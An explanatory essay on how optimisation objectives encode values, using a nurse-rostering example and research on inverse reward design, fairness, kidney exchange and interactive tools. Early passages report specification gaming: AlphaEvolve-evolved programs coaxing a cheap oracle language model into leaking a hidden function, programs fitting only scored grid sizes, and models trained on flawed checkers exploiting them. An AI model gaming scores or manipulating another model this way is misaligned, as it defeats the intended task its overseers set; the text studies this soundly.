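Engineers have met the same problem outside scheduling. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which make many candidate designs, score them, and produce variations of the best ones. In one story, a team evolved a lens system. An earlier paper, using another optimisation method, had identified two families of designs as probably optimal. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

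Nobody had set a maximum thickness, presumably because no optical engineer would have considered such a lens. Lehman and colleagues observe that scores often leave out experts' implicit knowledge, because experts don't think to exclude solutions they would find ridiculous. They believe these algorithms most often surprise their users because the score differs from the intended goal, but their evidence can't show how often this happens, since they chose 32 of the best stories from 90 submissions.

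The other case involves AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to evolve programs for a guessing game. A program earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden mathematical function. It could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 to ask an "oracle" a simple question. The oracle was a language model with access to the function and instructions never to reveal it completely.

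Scoring each program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers used a very cheap model, which sometimes revealed the function. When asked whether the function was periodic, for example, it might begin by restating it. The best programs soon specialised in getting the oracle to make this mistake as quickly as possible. The score counted correct guesses and money spent, and the rule against revealing the function was only in the oracle's instructions. The researchers stopped the leaks by accepting only "yes" or "no" from the oracle, though its answers were still often wrong.

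They saw a milder version of this in a tiling problem. Their written instructions asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but they scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. The evolved programs found optimal tilings for those sizes but were inconsistent on the others, which did not affect the score.

AlphaEvolve was a capable search program. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems the team tried and matched them on another 36. Georgiev and colleagues could block a loophole when they foresaw it. In a search for an unusual polygon, they wrote the score so that moving points almost on top of one another would not help.

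Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. But in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, the most time-consuming part of the project was revising the set-up until it matched the intended mathematical goal. Scheduling a ward is probably closer to the second case, because its goal is harder to state than a count of tiles in a grid.

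### Would a weaker search be safer?

If strong optimisation finds the gaps in a formulation, a manager might prefer a weaker solver, or ask for any feasible roster regardless of cost. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training language models with automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers, offers some support for this. It concludes that training exploits a consistent flaw only if the model can reach whatever triggers it. A flaw triggered by "python" reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. A flaw that took effect only half the time was not exploited.

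The ward's original problem is small enough to test the idea by counting. Of its 16,384 feasible rosters, only 844, or about 5%, give any nurse five or more nights, so a manager who drew one at random would probably avoid an extreme like the solver's. But 13,468 of the rosters, about 82%, put somebody on two nights running, and only 984, or 6%, both avoid that and give nobody more than two nights. A random roster would therefore usually still break a rule that the manager hadn't stated, and it would cost more than the cheapest one.

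Optimisation makes a missing rule more harmful when breaking that rule saves money. Suppose the manager has stated the limit of two nights but forgotten to ban consecutive ones. Of the rosters that respect the limit, 39% also avoid consecutive nights, and the share is exactly the same among the cheapest of them. Searching harder for savings makes no difference here, because under that limit consecutive nights cost the same as separate ones. Optimisation does make a missing limit on total nights more harmful, because giving Ana more nights saves money.

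Some gaps are also so obvious that any search would find them. Lehman and colleagues describe researchers who tried an automatic software repair program on a broken sorting routine. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the repaired routine passed by always returning an empty list. If the ward's modeller forgot the rule that somebody must work each night, the cheapest roster would be an empty one, and even a very weak solver could find it.

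### Treating the objective as evidence

In the methods described so far, a program treats the objective it receives as a complete statement of what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating it as evidence of what they want instead. *Reward* is the field's term for an objective that a program maximises. Designers usually choose an objective that works well in the situations they have in mind, so the program should infer which true goals would have made that objective a sensible choice for those situations.

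Suppose the ward manager wrote her objective last year, when all four nurses were part-time and none could work more than two nights a week. Minimising wages gave her sensible rosters. The objective "minimise wages, plus a penalty of 50 for each night beyond a nurse's second" would have given the same rosters, since nobody could work a third night, so we can't tell from her choice of the shorter version whether she cares about rest. If Ana then becomes available all week, a solver that takes the objective literally gives Ana seven nights. A program using inverse reward design would still treat both objectives as possible versions of what the manager wants.

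Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the assumption as a probability, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

```
P(stated w̃ | true w*)  ∝  exp( β × average of w*·φ(ξ) )
P(true w* | stated w̃)  ∝  P(stated w̃ | true w*) × P(w*)
```

Here ξ is a course of action, such as a roster, and φ(ξ) lists its measurable features, such as the wage bill and the number of nights beyond a nurse's second. The weights w determine how much each feature counts. The average is over the courses of action a program would choose by following the stated weights in the situations the designer had in mind. Under the first line, designers tend to choose objectives that lead to good results by their true standards, and β measures how reliably they do so. The second line uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true goal given the stated objective. In last year's weeks, each possible roster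 scores the same under both versions of the manager's goal, so her stated objective does not change the relative probability of the two versions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled the program's uncertainty about the goal with a cautious rule. The program finds each plan's worst result under any of the likely goals, then picks the plan whose worst result is best. On the ward, giving Ana seven nights costs 700 if only wages matter and 950 if the penalty applies. The roster with at most two nights each costs 770 either way, so the program chooses it.

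"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's test maps contained only dirt and grass besides the target, and her objective didn't mention lava. The new maps were 5% lava. Robots that followed the objective literally often drove through the lava, and robots using inverse reward design did so less often. All the methods did worse when the objective depended on a program that first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because that program could mistake lava for the target. The designer was also simulated, so the experiment did not test whether real people choose objectives the way the formula assumes.

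If the ward manager really does care only about wages, the cautious roster wastes 70 a week. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the same drawback in their robot, which avoids unfamiliar things whether they are lava or a pot of gold. The method also needs some way of representing the true goal. It could allow for rest because nights per nurse can be counted from the roster, but it could not account for the porters' shared car using data that contain only names, nights and wages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method to be most useful for showing when a program should ask the designer a question.

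## How values become constraints and weights

Suppose the modeller does ask, and the ward manager says she doesn't want nurses to work too many nights. The modeller still has to turn her answer into mathematics. The different ways of doing this can produce different rosters, and each implies a different view of how much a nurse's rest matters.

### Four formulas for one concern

Let f(x) be the wage bill for a roster x. Let kₙ(x) be the number of nights that nurse n works, and let g(x) be the number of nights beyond each nurse's second, added up over all four nurses. The modeller could write the manager's concern in any of these ways:

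```
hard limit         minimise f(x)   subject to g(x) ≤ b
penalty weight     minimise f(x) + w·g(x)
strict priority    first minimise g(x), and call its lowest value g*;
                   then minimise f(x)   subject to g(x) = g*
worst-off person   minimise the largest of k₁(x), k₂(x), k₃(x), k₄(x)
```

A hard limit implies that no saving can justify more than b extra nights, and that any number up to b is equally acceptable. If b is 0, the cheapest roster costs 770. If b is 1, Ana works a third night and the cost falls to 750. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that constraints can protect a value only weakly, because they do not rank the options within the limit. If a new housing development must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable design may include exactly that many.

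A penalty weight sets how much can be spent to spare a nurse an extra night. On the ward, a weight below 10 per extra night changes nothing, and Ana works all seven nights. Between 10 and 15 she works five, between 15 and 20 she works three, and above 20 nobody works more than two. Weights of 25 and 2,500 therefore give the same roster, so the manager may see no need to choose carefully between them, but they give different rosters if Cara and Dev fall ill and the only replacements are agency nurses at 300 a night. At 25, an extra night for Ana counts as 125, so she works five nights, whereas at 2,500 agency nurses cover three of the seven.

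Strict priority, which mathematicians call *lexicographic* ordering, ranks one goal absolutely above another, as Timefold ranks hard constraints above soft ones. If rest comes first, the ward pays for agency nurses even at 10,000 a night. If wages come first, Ana works all seven nights in an ordinary week, because the solver considers rest only when choosing between equally cheap rosters. This method suits a manager who can rank her goals but can't put prices on them, provided she wants the ranking to apply without exception.

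The last formula scores a roster only by how many nights the busiest nurse works. With seven nights split among four nurses, somebody must work at least two, so every roster in which nobody works more than two gets the best score. The wage bill has no effect. If the busiest nurse works three nights, the score is also the same however the others share the remaining four, as long as nobody else exceeds three. A modeller can fix this by next minimising the second-largest number of nights, then the third-largest, and so on, with cost last. The formula also needs a measure that means the same for everyone, but two nights are probably harder on Cara, who teaches on Friday mornings, than on a colleague who can sleep all day.

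It also matters which value becomes the objective and which becomes the constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit, subject to contracts that require some service to low-income neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access, subject to a budget. Both formulations include access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of access. Some values also make bad objectives on their own, as safety would for a carmaker, because cars are safest when parked.

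### How many refused requests equal one missing nurse

Anyone can work out the prices that a published set of weights implies. Ceschia, Dang and colleagues (2015), in *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)*, set the rules for a contest between solvers. A hard constraint requires a minimum number of nurses with each skill on each shift. The rules also give an optimal number, and falling short of it is one of several faults that carry a penalty:

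| Fault in the roster | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One nurse fewer than the optimal number | 30 |
| One working day too many or too few in a row | 30 |
| One day off too many or too few in a row | 30 |
| One working weekend above the contract's maximum | 30 |
| Work on only one day of a weekend, for a nurse who should work both or neither | 30 |
| One shift above or below the contract's limits for the whole period | 20 |
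| One shift of the same type too many or too few in a row | 15 |
| One shift that a nurse had asked not to work | 10 |

With weights of 30 and 10, one missing nurse counts as much as three refused requests. If everything else is equal, a solver will refuse two requests if that fills a place, but it will leave the place empty if that lets it grant four. At three, both choices score the same. This ratio applies only between the minimum and optimal numbers of nurses, because the minimum is a hard constraint and adding nurses above the optimal number does not improve the score.

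The weights are also the same for every nurse. Three refused requests for one nurse count the same as one each for three nurses, and a request for a day off to attend a funeral counts the same as one to attend a football match. A shift beyond the contract's maximum counts as much as two refused requests, whether or not the nurse wanted the extra money.

The rules include a sample evaluation with a total penalty of 1,695. Eight missing nurses account for 240 of this, and seven refused requests account for 70. A roster that supplied all eight nurses but refused 24 more requests would have the same total if nothing else changed. The two rosters would be very different to work under, so a manager needs the breakdown as well as the total. These weights were made for comparing solvers, and a real ward might reject them. An intensive care unit might well want a missing nurse to count for far more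 than three refused requests.

### Thresholds instead of weights in Danish hospitals

Some researchers doubt that planners should have to set weights at all. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a 2021 approach that sets weights automatically so that conflicting goals don't lead to poor rosters.

Böðvarsdóttir, Smet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving compromise solutions in nurse rostering by using automatically estimated acceptance thresholds*, drop the weights. They object that a weighted sum can favour unbalanced solutions and assumes that people can trade any two goals against each other. It can also penalise a schedule when nobody has lost anything. For example, if a ward has a general rule in favour of compact schedules and a nurse asks for a single isolated shift, granting her request breaks the rule even though it gives her what she wanted.

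They tested their alternative on a case from Danish hospitals with 13 *targets*, measurable features that practitioners look at when they judge a roster. Users rank the targets by priority instead of supplying weights. The program uses data about the ward and the period to estimate an acceptance threshold for each target, the worst value that would still be acceptable. It then takes the targets in order of priority, checks how far a roster can meet each threshold, and adds a hard constraint that keeps later steps from undoing the result.

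This combines strict priority with hard limits. A high-priority target only has to reach its threshold, so the solver can use any remaining freedom for lower-priority targets. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues report that the program took only a few minutes to produce rosters with little or no deviation from the thresholds. They also argue that it gives users clearer reasons for the trade-offs than a single weighted score does.

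The method requires less from planners, but somebody still makes value choices when ranking the targets and deciding how the program estimates the thresholds. A threshold based on the ward's own data is partly a forecast of what the ward can achieve. If a ward is badly short of staff, the program may classify a roster as acceptable because nothing better is possible, and the nurses may disagree.

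### A compromise that no weights select

A small example shows how a weighted sum can favour unbalanced solutions. Suppose only three rosters are possible, and the two criteria are how many unwelcome shifts Ana would work in a month and how many Ben would.

```
A = (0, 10)      B = (6, 6)      C = (10, 0)
```

All three are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no available roster improves one number without making the other worse. Now give Ana's number a weight w between 0 and 1, and Ben's number the rest, 1 − w. The scores are:

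```
A:  10(1 − w)      B:  6w + 6(1 − w) = 6      C:  10w
```

The scores of A and C always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less. B always scores 6, so no choice of weights selects it. Strict priority doesn't select B either, since putting Ana first gives A and putting Ben first gives C. Minimising the larger of Ana's and Ben's numbers does select B, because its larger number is 6 and the larger number for A and C is 10. Minimising the sum of the squares also selects B, with 72 for B and 100 for each of the others. So does minimising Ben's number with a hard limit of 6 on Ana's.

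A modeller who chooses a weighted sum has therefore ruled out the even split before anyone discusses the weights, so the choice of formula is itself a value choice. A weighted sum isn't necessarily the wrong choice, because the even split, B, contains 12 unwelcome shifts and the others only 10. Someone who cares most about the total can defend A.

If the problem comes up every month, the ward could instead alternate between A and C, so that Ana and Ben each average five unwelcome shifts a month, which is better than B for both of them. Somebody would have to remember whose turn it was. The plan also assumes that ten unwelcome shifts in one month are no worse than five in each of two.

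### What fairness can cost in total

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, study how much total benefit a group can lose by choosing a fair allocation. They measure each person's benefit as a utility and define the loss as a share of the largest possible total:

```
price of fairness  =  (largest total utility − total utility of the fair allocation)
                      / largest total utility
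```

One of their results concerns max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off person's utility as large as possible. It assumes that utilities are never negative, that everyone has the same maximum utility, and that the set of achievable utilities is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that if two outcomes are possible, any mixture of them is possible too. With n people, the price of max-min fairness is then at most:

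```
1 − 4n / (n + 1)²
```

For two people, the price of fairness is at most 1/9, or about 11%. In one case that reaches this limit, the total is highest when one person has 30 units and the other has 15. Each unit the second person gains then takes two from the first. Either could have 30 if the other accepted less. The fair outcome gives both 20, so the total falls from 45 to 40. The limit rises to 36% for four people and about 96% for a hundred. These are worst cases, and the loss in a particular problem may be far smaller or zero. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) extends the analysis to people whose maximum utilities differ.

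Real rosters often violate the convexity assumption. If a nurse's utility is 10 minus her number of unwelcome shifts, roster A gives Ana and Ben utilities of 10 and 0, and roster B gives them 4 each. Choosing B lowers the total from 10 to 8, a 20% loss, which is above the two-person limit. The limit doesn't apply because the ward has only three rosters and can't mix them. If the ward can alternate between A and C, each nurse averages 5, which is fair without lowering the total.

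The word "price" also implies that the largest total is the starting point. Someone could equally start from the fair outcome and ask how much Ben loses for the sake of efficiency. Under A, he loses all four units he would have had under B. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis concede in a later paper, *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), that the notion of the right objective can be fairly nebulous.

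### Kidney patients ranked by strangers

A modeller who has to express values as numbers could try to get the numbers from people. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and a solver looks for the best set of swaps. Most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc.

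The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which patient features a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. The three most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers then asked 289 other people to imagine allocating a single kidney. Each person saw all 28 pairings of eight fictional patients and chose who in each pair should receive the kidney, which produced 8,092 choices.

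A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turned the choices into scores. It assumes that people choose patient i over patient j with this probability, where p is a patient's score:

```
P(i chosen over j)  =  pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)
```

With the most popular patient's score set at 1, the others came out as follows:

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
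| 30 | 1 a month | no major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | no major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | no major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | no major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they think that patient matters. Under the model, about 81% of choices would favour the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the first more than four times as important. If nearly everyone slightly preferred one patient, the gap between the scores would still be huge.

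They therefore used the scores only to break ties. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, adds that number as a constraint, and then maximises the total score. This strict priority order matters because, if the scores could override the number of transplants, one patient of the first type would outweigh seven patients, one of each other type, whose scores add up to only 0.483. The respondents never expressed that preference, since they only compared two patients at a time.

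In 20 simulations of five years each, the program matched about 61.7% of pairs whether or not it used the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the program matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The exact scores hardly mattered, since replacing them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, gave very similar results.

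### Food donations and models that vote

Freedman and colleagues surveyed people with no particular stake in the exchange, but Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year with people involved in a charity, 412 Food Rescue. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that need it. Staff allocated donations by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places can mean longer drives for volunteers, so the charity had to decide how much extra driving greater equity was worth.

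The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. A program learned a model of each person's judgements from these answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed all the sessions, ten preferred the learned model and five their own rule.

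When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on, with zero for last place. Staff see the top twelve with explanations and make the final choice. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

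### Framing, changing answers and disagreement

Both projects face the objection that the way people are asked affects what they say. The kidney survey gave age as an example of a relevant feature, and 80 responses named it. Freedman and colleagues accept that the example probably influenced people, but expected the effect to be small because age had often come up in informal versions of the survey and existing policy already considers it. They also swapped the two patients' positions on the screen for half the respondents.

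In the food study, many participants found comparing pairs emotional because it made them think of real organisations, whereas one volunteer described writing explicit rules as "robotic". *WeBuildAI* deals with these reactions by letting people use both methods and choose between the results. A modeller looking only at predictive accuracy would have given one participant the learned model, which predicted 90% of his answers, but he chose his own rule, which predicted 76%. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices.

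People also change their minds. The same volunteer at first favoured smaller organisations in some comparisons and larger ones in others, then decided while writing her rule that size shouldn't matter. Lee and colleagues regard this as part of forming a view. In their study, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models, whereas the kidney respondents answered once, in seven minutes on average. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that moral judgements are inconsistent within and between people, so a program can predict only some of them. They present their study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

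Combining different people's answers is another problem. The kidney scores pool everyone's choices, so the final ranking may not match any one respondent's. The Borda rule keeps each person's ranking separate until the vote, and Lee and colleagues chose it because it is simple and robust to errors in the estimated preferences. But its result can depend on which options are listed. In their example, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, so b wins with three points to two for a and one for c. If c is removed, a and b tie.

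The votes themselves also had to be weighted. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes. The people who eat the food had no votes, and Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that the charity had no contact details for them. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent the clients' interests and planned to involve more groups later.

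### The case for writing weights down

Laufer and colleagues argue that being quantitative doesn't make optimisation ethically neutral. They follow a project from measurement to use and find value choices at every stage. One of their examples is an algorithm that helped allocate health services to 200 million Americans a year. It used patients' predicted future costs to estimate their needs. Because Black patients had historically received less access to care, the algorithm recommended too few of them for extra help. The weights in such a model would not look unfair, because the error is in what the model measures.

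They also object to people using the word "optimal" to justify a decision. Changing "minimise" to "maximise" makes the worst decision the optimal one, and with enough constraints any decision can be optimal. A ward manager who wanted to give a friend every weekend off could add rules until only her preferred roster was left, and the solver would correctly prove that roster optimal.

A manager who makes rosters by hand also trades missing nurses against refused requests, so keeping such judgements out of a formulation does not remove them. Her exchange rate may change from week to week or from nurse to nurse, and nobody else can look it up, and possibly she can't either. At 412 Food Rescue, building explicit models helped reveal inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. Once a weight is in a file, a nurse can ask why her request counts for 10, and the manager can change the number and see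 what happens to the roster.

Laufer and colleagues recommend documenting optimisation models, as researchers already do for datasets and machine learning models, so that outsiders can audit them. The documentation would have to cover more than the formulation. If a shirt company's model minimises the cost of cloth and selects a factory with dangerous working conditions, the formulation doesn't show whether the modeller left the conditions out deliberately or didn't know about them. The documentation also needs to be readable by the people affected. Any nurse could dispute the claim that one missing colleague is as bad as three refused requests, but few could object to the same claim written as "S1 = 30, S4 = 10".

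## Showing schedules to people and revising the model

Most nurses could look at next week's roster and say what is wrong with it, but few could say whether the model's penalty for refusing a request should be 10 or 15. *Interactive optimisation* uses this ability to spot problems by repeating a cycle of solving, inspecting the schedule and revising the model until the planner accepts a schedule.

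### From an objection to a line of mathematics

Suppose the ward has a limit of two nights per nurse, and the solver returns a roster that costs 770: Ana, Ben, Ana, Cara, Ben, Cara, Dev, from Monday to Sunday. The manager's comments could lead to these changes:

| What the manager says | What the modeller adds |
|---|---|
| Cara can't work Thursday nights | x = 0 for Cara on night 4 |
| Nobody should work two nights running | xₙₜ + xₙ,ₜ₊₁ ≤ 1 for each nurse n and t = 1, …, 6 |
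| Dev would rather not work Sundays | a penalty in the objective if Dev works night 7 |
| Leave Monday and Tuesday alone | x = 1 for Ana on night 1 and Ben on night 2 |

The last of these is a *lock*, which fixes part of a schedule while the solver changes the rest. A language model can sometimes do the modeller's part of this work, but someone still has to ask how long each change should last. Cara's teaching lasts a term and the lock is needed only this week, but the solver will apply both until someone deletes them.

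Solving again can also change more than the manager asked for. Once the formulation keeps Cara off Thursdays, 450 rosters cost 770, and the formulation does not favour those close to the first roster. Swapping Wednesday and Thursday would be enough and would change two nights. Giving Thursday to Dev would change only one, but the week would cost 775. If the staff have already made plans around the first roster, the modeller can add a penalty for each changed night. The solver then gives Dev the Thursday if the penalty is above 5, and chooses the swap if it is below 5.

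### The Problem-Solving Loop

Liu, Dwyer and colleagues gave a fuller account of this cycle in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*. They based it on interviews with seven radiation oncology professionals about planning a prostate cancer treatment in which a surgeon implants radioactive seeds. A plan has to give the tumour a high dose and nearby organs a low one, and the right balance can depend on the patient's age or medical history, which the formulation doesn't include.

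They call the cycle the *Problem-Solving Loop*, which consists of two smaller loops. In the model-defining loop, people study the problem, simplify it into a general formulation, enter the data for a particular case, and refine the constraints and objective. In the optimisation loop, the solver produces candidate solutions, and the user compares them, improves one by hand, or guides the solver by locking the good parts. The user then decides on a recommendation, which other people review and may send back.

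When a roster breaks an unstated constraint, the manager can improve the solution or the modeller can refine the formulation. If the manager swaps Cara's Thursday by hand, this week's roster is fine, but the rule is still missing from the model and the same fault can return next month. Changes by hand also have mixed effects on quality. If the modeller adds the rule, the solver will follow it from then on.

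Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, turned the framework into nine recommendations for designers of interactive tools. They checked how far 15 earlier tools followed them, then built their own tool and watched ten people use it:

| Recommendation | Support in 15 earlier tools | Response of the ten users |
|---|---|---|
| Show solutions and constraints in a familiar form | Very common | Most gave it 4 out of 5 |
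| Let users change the model | About half | Average of 4.5 for flexibility |
| Let users edit a solution and see the effect at once | About half | Everyone edited in every scenario |
| Keep a gallery of solutions | Rare | Average of 3 |
| Let users lock parts and re-solve the rest | About half | Nearly all found re-solving very useful |
| Show solutions side by side | Rare | Everyone approved, but few spent long comparing |
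| Generate deliberately different solutions | About half | Useful mainly for choosing where to start |
| Report progress during solving | Rare | Three saw no use for the spinning wheel |
| Record how each solution came about | Rare | Everyone wanted to be able to go back |

None of the ten participants had a background in computer science or optimisation. They planned visits by three electricians to twelve customers, each with a time window, and tried to keep the total distance short. The tool showed the routes on a street map beside a timetable. In the first scenario, the starting schedules were 30% worse than the best one. Eight people improved on them by hand, but nobody found the shortest routes that way. All ten found them once they could ask the solver to re-optimise.

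Later scenarios included requests that users could not express directly in the tool. They could lock a customer to an electrician or fix the order of two visits, but they could not exclude an electrician. When one customer did not want a particular electrician, most participants locked that customer to one of the other two. This met the request but also ruled out every schedule in which the other acceptable electrician made the visit. If a tool offers few types of constraint, users may therefore impose a rule that is stricter than the request.

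In the last scenario, a truck broke down halfway through the day. When participants moved its remaining customers to the other trucks and re-optimised, the solver often assigned some of those customers back to the broken truck, because no constraint excluded that truck. Nine people eventually produced a valid schedule. Most of them alternated between manual changes and re-optimisation, and three worked entirely by hand.

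The tool scored 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nobody used a conventional solver for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much of the participants' success came from following the nine recommendations.

### Schedules that differ on purpose

A planner can often raise more objections when she sees several schedules instead of one, but only if they differ in ways she cares about. A solver that lists the ten cheapest rosters may produce ten that are nearly identical. *Modelling to generate alternatives* avoids this by optimising for difference between solutions. Energy planners use it to find different mixes of power sources at similar cost.

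The solver first finds the lowest cost, f*, as usual. It then solves a new problem, in which x¹, x² and so on are the rosters that the planner has already seen:

```
maximise     z
subject to   z ≤ D(x, xᵏ)        for each roster xᵏ already shown
             f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f*
             x satisfies all the original hard constraints
```

D(x, xᵏ) is the number of nights on which the two rosters have different nurses. Since z cannot exceed the smallest of these differences, maximising it makes the new roster as different as possible from the earlier roster closest to it. The tolerance ε sets how much extra cost is acceptable. D is linear in the new roster's variables (it adds up 1 − xₙₜ over the seven assignments in xᵏ), so the same kind of solver can handle this problem.

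On the ward with no limit on nights, the first roster gives Ana all seven for 700. With a tolerance of 10%, the next may cost up to 770, and the roster that differs most from the first gives all seven nights to Ben, again because no rule limits them. The third roster gives neither Ana nor Ben more than two nights. In one version, they work two each and Cara works three, for 765. A manager who sees all three rosters learns that she could share out the work for less than 10% more, which she would not have learned from the cheapest roster alone.

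How to measure the difference between rosters is also a choice. With a limit of two nights per nurse, the rosters (Ana, Ben, Cara, Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev) and (Ben, Cara, Ana, Ben, Dev, Ana, Cara) differ on every night, yet each nurse works the same number of nights in both. If the manager cares about how evenly the nurses share the work, showing the second roster adds nothing.

In the electrician study, when participants received a list of customer requests, eight of the ten looked for the available schedule that already met the most requests, then worked on that one. Liu and colleagues suspect that time limits and simple problems discouraged further comparison. They expect alternatives to be more useful when goals conflict and nobody can reduce them to one number. San Francisco's school district faced such a problem when it used an interactive tool to choose start times.

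### Which rules conflict?

Sometimes the solver has no schedule to show. Suppose the ward has these three rules for next week:

1. One nurse works each night.
2. No nurse works more than two nights.
3. Dev is on leave all week.

Ana, Ben and Cara can cover six nights between them, but the week has seven. If the solver returns only "infeasible", the manager has to find the cause, which is easy when there are three rules but very hard when there are three thousand.

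A conflict explanation narrows the search. Povéda, Strahl and colleagues, in *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation*, use two standard definitions. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but dropping any one lets the rest hold. The ward's three rules form such a set. Dropping the first lets a night stay empty, dropping the second lets Ana work three nights, and dropping the third lets Dev cover the seventh. A *minimal correction subset* is a set of constraints whose removal makes the whole problem feasible, and which contains no constraint that could have been kept. Here, each of the three rules is a minimal correction subset on its own.

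A simple way to find the conflict is to leave out one rule at a time. Suppose the formulation also bans consecutive nights and keeps Cara off Thursdays. When the program drops the ban, the problem is still infeasible, so the ban isn't needed to explain the conflict and stays out. The same happens with the rule about Cara's Thursdays. Dropping any of the three numbered rules makes the problem feasible, so the program puts that rule back. After five checks, only the three conflicting rules remain. The conflict is "minimal" because it needs all three. A large problem may contain other conflicts, some with fewer rules.

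The explanation doesn't show which rule should be relaxed. The second rule is four constraints, one for each nurse. Relaxing only Ana's allows a roster that costs 750, while cancelling Dev's leave allows one that costs 770. The cheaper roster gives Ana an extra night, and whether that is better than cancelling Dev's leave is a value judgement.

Povéda and colleagues built their tool for the aircraft maker Airbus, where planners assign about 20 teams to between a few dozen and a thousand tasks whose times are already fixed, using as few teams as possible. When no allocation is feasible, a planner can go through the conflicts one by one and choose a constraint to relax in each. Alternatively, the tool shows a correction for the whole problem, the planner accepts only the parts she likes, and the tool calculates another for what remains. A third method makes every task optional and gives each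 a priority, which the planner can change to influence which tasks the solver leaves out.

The researchers wanted planners involved because much of the knowledge needed to deal with disruptions is implicit. But the project was at an early stage, and they still had to test with users whether these explanations help.

### Answering "why not this assignment instead?"

When a feasible schedule exists, people tend to ask about a particular alternative. Dev might ask why he works Sunday and Ben doesn't. The solver can answer by adding the alternative as a hard constraint and solving again. Take the roster Ana, Ben, Cara, Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, with the two-night limit, the ban on consecutive nights and Cara's free Thursdays all in the formulation. Three questions about it get three kinds of answer:

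- *Why doesn't Cara work Thursday?* No feasible roster allows it, and the conflict is with the rule about her Thursdays.
- *Why doesn't Dev work two nights?* He could, but the cheapest such roster costs 775, which is 5 more.
- *Why doesn't Ben work Sunday?* He could, at no extra cost. The solver happened to return a different roster.

The last answer may annoy Dev, but from it the manager can see that she is free to consider who worked last Sunday. She would not see this if the explanation made up a reason for the choice.

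*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to answer such questions without solving the whole problem again. The program represents every possible assignment, such as "operator 1 does job B", as an argument, and incompatible arguments "attack" each other. For example, two assignments of the same job to different operators attack each other. A schedule passes if none of its assignments attack each other and together they attack every assignment left out. A schedule that leaves a job undone fails, because none of its assignments attack the ones that would cover that job.

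The program then changes the attacks to reflect efficiency. It checks whether moving a job from the busiest operator to someone else, or swapping two jobs, would reduce the largest workload. If operator 1 has jobs of five and three hours and operator 2 has one of four hours, moving the three-hour job reduces the largest workload from eight hours to seven, so the schedule fails. The failed check shows which move would improve the schedule. Other checks cover skills, equipment and the order of each operator's jobs.

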